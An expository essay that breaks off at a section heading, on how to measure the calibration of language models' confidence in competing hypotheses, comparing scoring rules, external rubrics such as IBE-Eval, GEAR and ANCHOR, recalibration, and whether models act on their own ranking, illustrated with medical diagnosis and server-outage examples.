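# Calibration of language models' own confidence in competing hypotheses

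## Calibration, hypotheses and how language models assign probabilities

A language model, a program trained to continue text, can offer several explanations for the same facts and attach a degree of confidence to each. Suppose a doctor describes a 74-year-old patient with a new headache at one temple and jaw pain when chewing. The model replies that the cause has a 70% probability of being giant cell arteritis (an inflammation of arteries in the head), 20% of being a jaw joint disorder and 10% of being migraine. These diagnoses form a hypothesis set, meaning the competing explanations considered for one observation. The model's own ranking is the order of these hypotheses by the probability it assigns them.

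The patient either has giant cell arteritis or does not, so no test on this one patient can confirm or refute the model's 70%. The number can be tested only across many cases. If the doctor collects a hundred diagnoses to which the model gave 70%, and about seventy turn out to be true, the model's confidence at that level matches the share of diagnoses that are true. This match is called calibration. Likewise, diagnoses given 20% should be true about one time in five.

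*DDx-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark built from brain and spine imaging cases, requires a model to list four diagnoses with probabilities that sum to 1, and to revise the list after each scan it requests. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 70 case descriptions, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses, and compared the probability of the chosen diagnosis with how often the choice was correct. One of the models, Jev, returns a probability for every option without writing any text. In the 52 cases whose list contained the correct diagnosis, Jev gave its chosen diagnosis an average probability of 66% and was right 50% of the time. On 172 multiple-choice examination questions from the same specialty, its average confidence and its accuracy were both about 92%. The sample of 52 cases is small (the 95% interval for the 50% accuracy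 runs from 37% to 63%), but the contrast suggests that a model's calibration depends on the task.

### Generating hypotheses and selecting among them

Philosophers call reasoning from an observation to an explanation abduction. In the logical form Charles Sanders Peirce gave it, roughly, someone observes a surprising fact, sees that the fact would be a matter of course if a certain hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. On the usual reading, Peirce meant the forming of new hypotheses. In 1965 Gilbert Harman used the name "inference to the best explanation" for something different, accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Peter Lipton later combined the two into one process that first generates a limited set of candidates and then selects among them. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues,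 2026) adopts this two-stage account for language models, where some researchers had used "abduction" for writing an explanation from scratch and others for picking one from a list. Medical diagnosis involves both stages, since a doctor or a model must think of giant cell arteritis before weighing it against migraine.

The two stages can fail separately. If the true diagnosis never gets onto the list, selection yields at most what Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) treats this as a serious problem for the textbook form of the inference, since a reasoner can hardly ever consider every possible explanation. In terms of probability, the problem concerns the remainder, the probability that none of the listed hypotheses is true. The model in the opening example gave 70%, 20% and 10%, which leaves a remainder of zero and,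 read literally, rules out every other disease.

In 18 of the 70 cases studied by Madrid-García and colleagues, no candidate was the correct diagnosis. The models had to choose one anyway, and six of the nine model set-ups gave at least one of these wrong answers a probability of 90% or more. The researchers then added "None of the above" to every list. GPT-6 Sol, the most accurate model in the study, never selected it. GPT-6 Luna selected it in 4 of the 18 cases where it was correct. A small model called Laya selected it in 9 of those cases, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where a listed diagnosis was correct, so it seems to have used the option indiscriminately rather than recognized when the correct diagnosis was missing. Probabilities that sum to 1 over a list are therefore best read as conditional on the list containing the correct hypothesis.

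Selecting a hypothesis also requires a criterion. Salimi and colleagues mention explanatory virtues such as simplicity, coherence with background knowledge and predictive power. A reasoner can instead use credence, its degree of belief that a hypothesis is true. Only a credence, or a number that someone interprets as one, can be calibrated in the sense used here.

### Calibration and discrimination

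A source of confidences is calibrated if, for every value *p* it assigns, the hypotheses assigned *p* are true with frequency *p*. Discrimination is the ability to rank true hypotheses above false ones, regardless of the exact values assigned. Neither property implies the other.

A forecaster who answers 50% to every statement in a collection that is half true is perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of the statements given 50% are true. However, these answers are useless for telling true statements from false ones. In weather forecasting, the same approach is called the climatological forecast, which always gives the long-run frequency of rain for the date. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) points out that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they do not concentrate probability on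 particular outcomes. For a set of four hypotheses of which exactly one is true, the equivalent is to give each of them 25%.

Three measures are common in this field, and each responds to something different.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. The penalty for one hypothesis is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect.

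To compute expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts the hypotheses into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin, the evaluator takes the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of hypotheses that are true. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of hypotheses in each bin. Lower values are again better. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel out.

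AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often one would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

The table shows all three measures for four invented forecasters, who each judge the same ten hypotheses, five true and five false. Each distinct confidence value has its own bin.

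| Forecaster | Confidence in the five true hypotheses | Confidence in the five false hypotheses | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% for all | 50% for all | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Measured | 80% for four, 20% for one | 20% for four, 80% for one | 0.16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Overconfident | 95% for four, 5% for one | 5% for four, 95% for one | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Well ordered, badly scaled | 90% for all | 80% for all | 0.33 | 0.45 | 1 |

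The measured and the overconfident forecasters rank the hypotheses in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. Rescaling the probabilities doesn't change AUROC as long as the order stays the same, but it does change the other two measures. The badly scaled forecaster ranks every true hypothesis above every false one, yet it has a worse Brier score than the forecaster who always answers 50%, because it gives 80% to five hypotheses that are all false.

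The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it can be split into parts that measure each. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the general formula, in which the expected score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the problem itself. With half the hypotheses true, the uncertainty here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every forecaster. The always-50% forecaster has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its score is 0.25. The measured forecaster has a discrimination of 0.09 and no miscalibration, so its score is 0.16. The overconfident forecaster has the same discrimination but a miscalibration of 0.0225, so its score is 0.1825. The badly scaled forecaster has the maximum discrimination, 0.25, but a miscalibration of 0.325, so its score is 0.325.

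Real models can also rank differently on calibration error and AUROC. On the rheumatology cases, among the models that return probabilities without writing text, Clef had the lowest calibration error (0.066, against 0.113 for GPT-6 Luna), while GPT-6 Luna had the highest AUROC (0.876). Clef gave 90% or more to only 5 of its 52 answers, all correct, whereas GPT-6 Luna did so for 22 and was right on 21. A clinic that wants to accept confident answers and send the rest to a doctor might reasonably prefer GPT-6 Luna, despite its higher calibration error.

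Researchers disagree about how much weight to give calibration or discrimination alone. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC and deliberately omits calibration, on the grounds that the confidences models state are often on the wrong scale but may still be useful for ranking. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, argue that discrimination alone gives an incomplete and possibly misleading picture of reliability. The choice depends on how people will use the output. A ranking is enough to decide which diagnosis to investigate first, but deciding whether a 10% chance of a dangerous disease justifies an invasive test requires a calibrated probability. *Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic tool for clinics with few resources,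 had a measured calibration error of 0.275. Its designers chose to present a ranked list with severity labels instead of probabilities, because a reader will take a printed probability at face value.

### Why the scoring rule matters

A proper scoring rule is a rule for grading forecasts under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its actual probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier was looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and the Brier score meets the requirement. Suppose the forecaster's actual probability is *q* and the report is *p*. The expected penalty is

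*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when *p* = *q*, so the honest report is the only optimal one.

If the actual probability is 70%, for example, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 50%, and 0.30 for a report of 100%. If the penalty were the distance between *p* and *y* instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest report and only 0.30 for the report of 100%, so exaggerating would improve the score. DDx-TRACE, an existing evaluation, has this problem. It adds up the probability a model puts on matching or acceptable diagnoses and subtracts the probability it puts on the others. This is a sensible summary of how the model distributed its probability, but it is linear in the stated numbers. If a model is 60% confident in one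 diagnosis and 40% confident in another, and only one will match, its expected score by its own probabilities is 0.04 if it states them and 0.20 if it puts everything on the more likely diagnosis.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper scoring rule either, since a forecaster who always answers 50% can get a perfect score without knowing anything about the individual hypotheses. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, confirmed this in a simulation with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. Always answering 50% gave an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. They also simulated a forecaster that based its confidence on each question's difficulty and ignored the answer. It did well on all three measures, with an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

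The second forecaster gives every answer to the same question the same confidence, so it doesn't rank the hypotheses within a set. Its good scores come entirely from telling easy questions from hard ones. A forecaster can therefore score well on results pooled over many questions without identifying which of three diagnoses is most likely, which is one reason why the calibration of whole sets needs separate tests.

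### From the next token to a hypothesis

A language model does not begin with hypotheses. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*) over all tokens *j*.

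The temperature *T* is 1 by default in this formula. Lowering it concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. The program then draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

That product is the probability of one string of words, but a hypothesis can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the capital of France, which a model might give as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it.

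Adding the probabilities of different names for the same hypothesis can change which hypothesis ranks first. For example, giant cell arteritis is also called "GCA" and, in older usage, "temporal arteritis". Suppose a model asked for a single diagnosis would write "migraine" with probability 30%, "giant cell arteritis" with 25%, "temporal arteritis" with 20% and "GCA" with 15%. "Migraine" is the most likely string, but giant cell arteritis is the most likely diagnosis because its three names have a total probability of 60%.

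Nobody can list every wording, so researchers approximate the sum. They can sample several answers and count how many share a meaning. Lamb and colleagues, for instance, group two answers together when a separate model classifies each as implying the other. Any classification errors affect the result, and a simple count of ten samples can only give probabilities in multiples of 10%. Researchers can also fix the wording in advance. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) supplies a list of candidate diagnoses, reads off the log-probability of each label at the same place in a structured answer, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This removes the problem of synonyms, but the rescaling again assigns no probability to diagnoses outside the list.

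Even a perfect sum over wordings is only the probability that the model will *give* a certain answer. Whether it can also serve as the probability that the answer is *true* is an empirical question, though there is some reason to hope so. In pretraining, the first phase of training on large amounts of text, the penalty at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This logarithmic score is strictly proper, like the Brier score, so exaggerated probabilities raise the expected penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues cite strong evidence that base models, which have only been pretrained, tend to be calibrated about the next token. But pretraining scores the model against what people wrote, which closely matches the truth when a multiple-choice question is followed by its answer key but may not when the text concerns a popular misconception.

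A percentage that the model writes out, such as the "70%" in the opening example, is an explicit confidence. It is also a string of tokens like any other, so the model might have had a 40% chance of writing "70%" and a 30% chance of writing "80%". An implicit ranking is inferred by an observer from samples, token probabilities, choices or internal activity. The way the model generates text does not guarantee that this ranking agrees with the explicit confidence.

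Most people never use a base model, because developers first post-train it to follow instructions and work through problems rather than just continue text. Some of this training adjusts the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Another widely used form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains the model on problems whose answers a computer can check. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Unlike the penalty in pretraining, this reward is not a proper scoring rule for the probabilities with which the model answers. If the model's best available answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the model maximises its expected reward by giving that answer every time, and anyone who estimates its confidence by counting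 its samples will get 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-training of this general kind systematically breaks the calibration of base models.

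## The system's own ranking and an external rubric

In work on competing explanations, "score" has three meanings. It can mean a number that expresses the system's own ranking, such as the 70%, 20% and 10% that the model gave for the patient with a headache at one temple. It can also mean points from an external rubric, which is a scoring function for explanations that someone other than the system defines. For example, a hospital might rate each diagnosis out of ten for its simplicity and for how many symptoms it explains. Finally, it can mean the grade an evaluator gives the model's numbers after a biopsy has settled the diagnosis, using a scoring rule such as the Brier score.

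Only the scoring rule requires knowing which hypothesis is true, and an evaluator can apply it to the model's own ranking or to the rubric. Suppose the rubric gives 8 points to giant cell arteritis, 9 to a jaw joint disorder and 3 to migraine. Dividing by the total converts these points to probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%. If the biopsy confirms giant cell arteritis, the Brier score averaged over the three hypotheses is 0.05 for the model's probabilities and 0.20 for the converted points. Repeating this comparison over many patients would show which set of probabilities was more accurate. However, treating the points as probabilities is the evaluator's choice, because the rubric measures simplicity and coverage rather than the chance that a diagnosis is true.

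Rubrics are attractive when outcomes won't be known until later. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) concerns language models that grade written reasons for an investment before anyone knows the returns. It treats these models as measuring instruments with unknown calibration, and cites earlier findings that they give higher grades to longer and more confidently phrased rationales, whether or not the underlying judgment is sound. Because nobody can yet check the grade against the returns, a reader may easily mistake it for a probability of success.

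Before language models existed, the philosopher Peter Lipton drew a similar distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant, simple and unifying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the distinction to language models and argues that they may be good at producing lovely explanations that are unlikely to be true. A rubric of explanatory virtues measures loveliness, and a method called IBE-Eval gives some early evidence on how well loveliness predicts truth.

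### IBE-Eval, a rubric with fitted weights

Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) described IBE-Eval in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* and tested it on explanations from GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. These models are now several generations old, so the accuracies are mainly of historical interest.

IBE-Eval starts from a question with two candidate answers, such as whether a balloon expanded because someone blew into it or because someone pricked it. The language model explains each candidate as a chain of if-then steps and adds the assumption behind each step. GPT-3.5 then translates the steps into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and a separate program tries to prove the conclusion from the premise. Other programs measure other properties of the explanation. A linear regression combines the results into one score per explanation, and IBE-Eval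 selects the candidate with the higher score.

The researchers set the weights using training questions with known answers. They labelled each explanation 1 if it supported the correct answer and 0 otherwise, then fitted the regression to predict the label. The table gives the accuracy for explanations written by GPT-3.5 on COPA and E-CARE, two collections of questions about causes and effects. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

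| Criterion | What IBE-Eval measures | COPA | E-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the program can prove the conclusion | 51% | 54% |
| Parsimony (proof depth) | Number of rules in the proof | 67% | 66% |
| Parsimony (concept drift) | Number of nouns absent from the premise and conclusion | 67% | 66% |
| Coherence | How strongly each "if" clause implies its "then" clause, on average | 66% | 56% |
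| Linguistic uncertainty | Amount of hedging, such as "might" or "probably" | 70% | 59% |
| All combined | Weighted sum from the regression | 77% | 74% |

Consistency was almost useless because the models wrote provable explanations about as often for wrong answers as for right ones. Explanations of wrong answers tended to be longer and to introduce more new concepts. The combined score reached 70% to 74% accuracy on the Llama models' explanations. When asked directly which of two explanations was more plausible, GPT-3.5 was right 43% to 63% of the time. Human evaluators, who were among the paper's authors, reached 90% or more on a sample of the same pairs.

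IBE-Eval is an external rubric because its designers supply the criteria, the ways of measuring them, and the labelled answers that determine how much each criterion counts. The language model supplies the explanations, including their length, concepts and hedging. In a separate regression analysis, Dalal and colleagues found that hedging was the strongest predictor of whether an explanation supported the correct answer. If a model writes "might" more often when defending a weak hypothesis, its hedging may reflect its own confidence, and part of the rubric's success could come from the model's implicit ranking of the hypotheses.

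The prompt also asked the model to name the more plausible option after explaining both. That choice directly expresses the model's own ranking, but IBE-Eval does not use it, and the published comparison covers only the GPT-3.5 judge and the human evaluators. The experiment shows that the rubric outperformed GPT-3.5 as a judge of bare explanations, but not whether it outperformed the choices of the models that wrote them.

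Since the regression predicts whether an explanation supports the correct answer, one could also test its output for calibration. The scores would first have to be converted to probabilities, because IBE-Eval scores each explanation separately, so the scores for two rival answers need not sum to 1, and a linear regression can return values below 0 or above 1. If the converted scores were well calibrated, that result would apply only to the fitted regression, and the language model that wrote the explanations might still be badly calibrated.

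### GEAR, a rubric without correct answers

IBE-Eval needs correct answers to set its weights, but the rubric that He, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *GEAR* does not. The hypotheses in *GEAR* are small computer programs that turn an input into an output, so another program can run them and compare their predictions. The rubric has three criteria.

- **Consistency:** a hypothesis must reproduce every observation the model received.
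- **Generalizability:** a hypothesis should give a prediction for as many other inputs as possible.
- **Diversity:** the hypotheses in a set should make different predictions.

Suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all produce the output 1. A table listing these three pairs fits the data but predicts nothing else. Reversing the digits also fits, since 100 becomes 001. So do dividing the number by itself, which works for everything except zero, and always answering 1. If the inputs are real numbers, GEAR rates "always answer 1" as the most general of the four rules because it applies to every real number.

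GEAR measures the diversity of hypotheses in two ways. The first, γ, is the average number of different predictions per input. The second, β, is one minus the ratio of shared to distinct predictions, averaged over all pairs of hypotheses. For example, suppose that for the inputs 0, 1 and 2, one hypothesis predicts 1, 2 and 3, and another predicts 1, 2 and 2. They make four distinct input-output predictions over three inputs, so γ is 4/3. They share two of those four, so β is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

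He and colleagues collected 50,340 hypotheses from nine models on 1,500 problems, and only 17,835 were consistent with the observations. The researchers also object to benchmarks that accept a single reference answer, which by their estimate mark about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as incorrect. This is a fair objection to all-or-nothing marking of one guess, but it applies less to grading probabilities, because a forecaster who gives five equally plausible hypotheses 20% each has made no mistake when four turn out false.

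GEAR does not take a model's confidence into account. Two models could propose the same four rules for the numbers above, one with 90% confidence in "always answer 1" and the other with 90% confidence in reversing the digits, and GEAR would score them identically. High diversity also guarantees that many of the predictions are false. If each input has one correct output and γ is 3, then on average at least two of the three predictions for an input are wrong. This is acceptable in a measure of how widely a model searches, but GEAR's scores can't be used to decide which hypothesis to believe.

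He and colleagues compare individual hypotheses in one experiment. They score each hypothesis by averaging its coverage with the diversity it adds to the hypotheses already in the set, then check pairs of consistent hypotheses against hidden observations. In most settings the higher-scoring hypothesis was more likely to fit the hidden observations, though the advantage shrank as the number of hidden observations grew from one to four. The rubric can therefore distinguish better hypotheses from worse ones to some extent. However, a hypothesis's score also depends on what else is in the set. A duplicate scores lower because it adds no diversity, even though repeating a hypothesis doesn't make it less likely to be true.

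### Two questions for deciding whose ranking it is

IBE-Eval and GEAR are fairly clear cases, but many systems mix a model's judgments with their designers' rules. Two questions help to sort these mixed systems.

- **Source:** does the number derive from the system's own assessment of whether the hypothesis is true?
- **Control:** does the number govern what the system asserts or does next?

The ranking is the system's own if both answers are yes, and external if both are no. If only one is yes, the other shows which part of the claim to ownership is missing.

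In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' confidence affects their choice to answer multiple-choice questions or decline. In Gemma 3 27B, they recorded the difference in internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference to the model's activity made it decline less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often. This is evidence that an internal confidence signal helps cause the behaviour, at least for this model and this kind of decision.

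Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for the same link across a wider range of decisions. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields. Some prompts asked for a probability, such as the chance that a patient had chronic kidney disease, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They inferred one degree of belief per case from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, and also did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance index (a generalisation of AUROC) of roughly 0.8 to 0.95. Weaker models were much less predictable. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) warns that a model's stated uncertainty may not match its actions, and notes that earlier work rarely tested whether models act on their confidence when the payoffs change.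 An evaluator therefore has to check, for each model and task, whether confidence controls decisions.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered a question, rated its confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. Across four models and two sets of questions, confidence stated in words predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct (AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher). Confidence computed from token probabilities mostly showed no such gap.

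A model that acted faithfully on a poor assessment of truth would produce the same gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence is something other than such an assessment. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model withheld an answer but was close to useless for predicting correctness. This suggests that the ratings partly express a readiness to commit to an answer, though the inference relies on token probabilities capturing most of the model's evidence about the answer.

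### A rubric written in the prompt

Whether a model's scores for its own hypotheses express its confidence in them depends on what it was asked to rate. Suppose a clinic tells a model to rate each of its diagnoses from 1 to 5 for simplicity and for the number of symptoms explained. The model produces these scores, but they are not assessments of whether the diagnoses are true. The model would be giving an explicit confidence if the clinic instead asked how likely each diagnosis was to be correct.

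Models do not always follow a rubric's wording closely. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers in a rubric without changing its meaning, so that 1 rather than 5 stood for "excellent". A model that follows the wording should reverse its answers. They tested seven models on five benchmarks, allowing for the variation in a model's ratings when it repeats the same task. In 34 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, reversing the scale reduced agreement by more than repetition did. Gemma-4-31B, for example, repeated its own ratings of text summaries 97.7% of the time under the same scale but gave the equivalent rating only 80.8% of the time under the reversed one, so its ratings evidently depended partly on the digit itself.

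A model's overall verdict can also differ from its ratings on individual criteria. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), the best-fitting weighted combination of criterion ratings explained between 10% (DeepSeek-R1-32B) and 74% (GPT-4o-mini) of the variation in overall verdicts. The rest might reflect the model's own view of which answer is right, but it might equally be noise or a bias toward long answers, so an evaluator who wants the model's view has to ask for it separately.

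Whether the rubric controls the system's choice depends on whether "the system" includes the program around the model. If that program automatically keeps the explanation with the highest rating, the rubric determines what the program and model together output. The tournament has the same role in Google's Co-Scientist, which ranks research hypotheses by having a model compare them. In such systems, a model on its own might still favour a different hypothesis when asked to choose a test or place a bet.

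### Probabilities assembled from a model's factors

*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probabilities of two competing hypotheses, such as whether noodles cook more efficiently in hot water or in warm water. A language model first writes sentences for and against each hypothesis and extracts up to 80 factors from them, such as the breakdown of starch or the risk of overcooking. When a new fact arrives, such as the cook being at high altitude, the method retrieves the relevant factors, and the model estimates the probability of the first hypothesis given each one.

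ANCHOR combines these estimates in two ways. One is a naive Bayes model, which treats the factors as independent pieces of evidence once the hypothesis is fixed. It gives both hypotheses an equal prior probability. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the model's estimates for the active factors, the probability of the first hypothesis is

φ₁φ₂… / [φ₁φ₂… + (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂)…].

The other is a Bayesian network in which related factors share a hidden cause that the language model proposes. This avoids counting similar evidence twice. The final probability is a weighted average of the two results.

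The designers' choices can change the system's confidence even when the language model's judgments stay the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are two active factors, and the model's estimates for them are 70% and 80%. Naive Bayes gives 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or 90%. If both factors share one hidden cause, which the model considers 80% likely under the first hypothesis and 20% likely under the second, the network gives 74%. Qiu and colleagues weight the two results equally when the language model is Qwen2.5-72B, which would produce 82% here. For the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, they give naive Bayes a weight of 0.8, which would produce 87%.

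In ANCHOR, the language model supplies the factors and the estimates, while the designers set the equal prior, the form of the network and the weights. The model's estimates contribute to ANCHOR's performance. When the researchers replaced them with coarse values based on whether a factor supported a hypothesis, opposed it or was neutral, agreement with human judgments fell from an F1 score of 0.596 to 0.483 with Qwen2.5-72B. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) But which model supplies the estimates seems to matter little. Replacing Qwen2.5-72B with GPT-4o-mini for this step changed accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on four datasets. Either the two models give similar estimates, or the surrounding structure largely determines the result.

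The final probability determines which hypothesis ANCHOR selects, but not which one its language model would select alone. On Today, a dataset about the order of events, ANCHOR with Qwen2.5-72B was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% when the same model was asked directly for a probability. The two must therefore have chosen different hypotheses in at least 23% of cases. It would be a mistake to report ANCHOR's ranking as Qwen's, because the whole system produces it.

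The assembled system may still be poorly calibrated. Qiu and colleagues describe its probabilities as calibrated, but their main tests measure agreement with human comparisons and the accuracy of choices. They acknowledge that their data are weak for calculating metrics like expected calibration error.

### Recalibrated probabilities

Recalibration uses labelled outcomes to adjust a model's scores without changing the model. A common method, temperature scaling, changes the temperature of the softmax. Kumaran and colleagues chose the temperature that minimised expected calibration error on 1,000 separate questions. A temperature of 2 would move the diagnoses from 70%, 20% and 10% to 52%, 28% and 20%.

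The adjustment doesn't change the order within the hypothesis set, so the ranking is still the model's own, but the numbers now depend partly on the evaluator's labels. Good calibration would therefore reflect both the model and the adjustment. The model doesn't act on the adjusted numbers unless someone puts them into its prompt, so a doctor could be relying on 52% while the model recommends its next test based on something closer to 70%.

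Kumaran and colleagues state that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of confidences and so leaves AUROC unchanged. It does preserve the ranking of options within one question, but it can change the ranking across questions that have more than two options. Suppose one hypothesis set has probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and another has 48%, 26% and 26%. At a temperature of 0.5, the top hypothesis in the first set rises to 51% and the top one in the second rises to 63%, so their order reverses. An evaluator who pools hypotheses from many questions should therefore measure discrimination again after rescaling.

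Other adjustments can change the ranking so much that they become external rubrics. A regression like the one in IBE-Eval also learns from labelled outcomes, but it weighs several features and can rank first a hypothesis that the model would have ranked last.

### Rubrics absorbed in training

A rubric can also be used to train a model, and it is then no longer external. He and colleagues used GEAR to build pairs of hypotheses in which one was better because it ran without errors, fitted the observations, or scored higher for coverage and diversity. They then trained three small models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. With their best training schedule, the share of usable programs from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 15% to 97%. The share of held-out problems for which at least one of three hypotheses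 was correct rose from 0.4% to 6.5%.

After such training, GEAR's criteria influence which hypotheses the model proposes even when the prompt contains no rubric. Sampling the model many times and counting its answers therefore partly measures that influence. The ranking passes the control test because it governs what the model asserts, but it is less clear whether it passes the source test. A hypothesis's fit to the observations is evidence that it is true, and hypotheses with a higher combined score for coverage and diversity were somewhat more likely to fit hidden observations. But part of that score depends on how much a hypothesis differs from earlier ones, which is a reason to propose it but not evidence that it is true.

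Models may increasingly absorb rubrics for good explanations through training. Salimi and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning that rewards explanatory virtues, and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* argues that models already learn to favour loveliness because their training rewards text that people find compelling. A clinic could test for this by collecting cases in which the simplest diagnosis was wrong. If a model trained to prefer simple explanations kept sampling the simplest diagnosis but gave it a low probability when asked, the rubric would have changed what the model proposes but not its stated confidence. If the stated probability was also too high, the rubric would have become part of how the model judges what is true, and a calibration test would count the error against the model.

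## Why calibration should concern the system's own ranking, and the objections

An evaluator can already convert rubric points into probabilities and check them against outcomes, so testing the model's own ranking as well needs a justification. The argument for this additional test has four premises.

1. Calibration relates a forecaster's probabilities to outcomes, and a rubric score is not a probability until someone maps it to one (conceptual).
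2. After the mapping, a calibration test measures the combination of model, rubric and mapping, which can be accurate while the model's own confidence is not (conceptual).
3. What the system asserts, investigates and does follows its own ranking (empirical).
4. An honest report of uncertainty matches the ranking of the system that makes it (conceptual).

The conclusion is that a good result for a rubric doesn't show that the system itself is calibrated. Anyone who wants to trust the system's reports, or let it act unsupervised, has to test its own ranking. The argument's conceptual premises depend on what calibration and honesty mean, and its empirical premise could be true of some models and false of others.

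Suppose a company's website goes down and a model proposes two explanations. Either a failed disk alone caused the outage, or a network fault and an expired security certificate caused it together. A rubric that rewards simplicity gives the first explanation 0.9 and the second 0.6. The model's own confidence is 0.3 in the first and 0.7 in the second. In past cases, explanations with a rubric score of 0.9 were true 70% of the time.

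### From a score to a probability

The scores of 0.9 and 0.6 can't both be probabilities, because the explanations exclude each other and the scores add up to 1.5. Converting scores to probabilities requires comparing past scores with outcomes. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which concerns language models that grade answers, describes several ways to fit a map from scores to probabilities using labelled cases. Some have only one or two adjustable numbers, and others are more flexible. In the server example, the map is a single count, which turns 0.9 into 70% but gives no value for 0.6. If explanations scored 0.6 had been true half the time, the mapped values would be 70% and 50%, which still add up to more than 100% because the map treats each explanation separately.

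Suppose the 70% comes from 100 past explanations, and the model had given 20 of them a confidence of 30%. If 14 of those 20 were true, along with 56 of the other 80, the mapped score was right about the 20 and the model was badly underconfident. If only 6 of the 20 were true, along with 64 of the other 80, the model's 30% was right and the 70% is an average over two very different groups. The mapped rubric is equally well calibrated in both cases, because 70 of the 100 explanations are true either way, so we can't tell from its record which case we are in.

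| Number | What an engineer can learn from it | What it doesn't predict |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score of 0.9 | The single-cause explanation does well on the rubric's criteria | How often such explanations are true, or whether the model will examine the disk |
| Mapped value of 70% | Seven in ten past explanations with this score were true | Whether the model will examine the disk |
| Model's confidence of 0.3 in a single cause | The model favours the other explanation | Whether three in ten such explanations are true |
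| Model's confidence of 0.7 in two faults | The model will probably look for a network or certificate problem first | How sure the model must be before it applies a fix |

An engineer who sees only the 70% would expect the model to recommend a new disk. If the model acts on its own ranking, it will check the certificate instead, and the engineer will have no explanation for that choice.

### Whether models act on their own ranking

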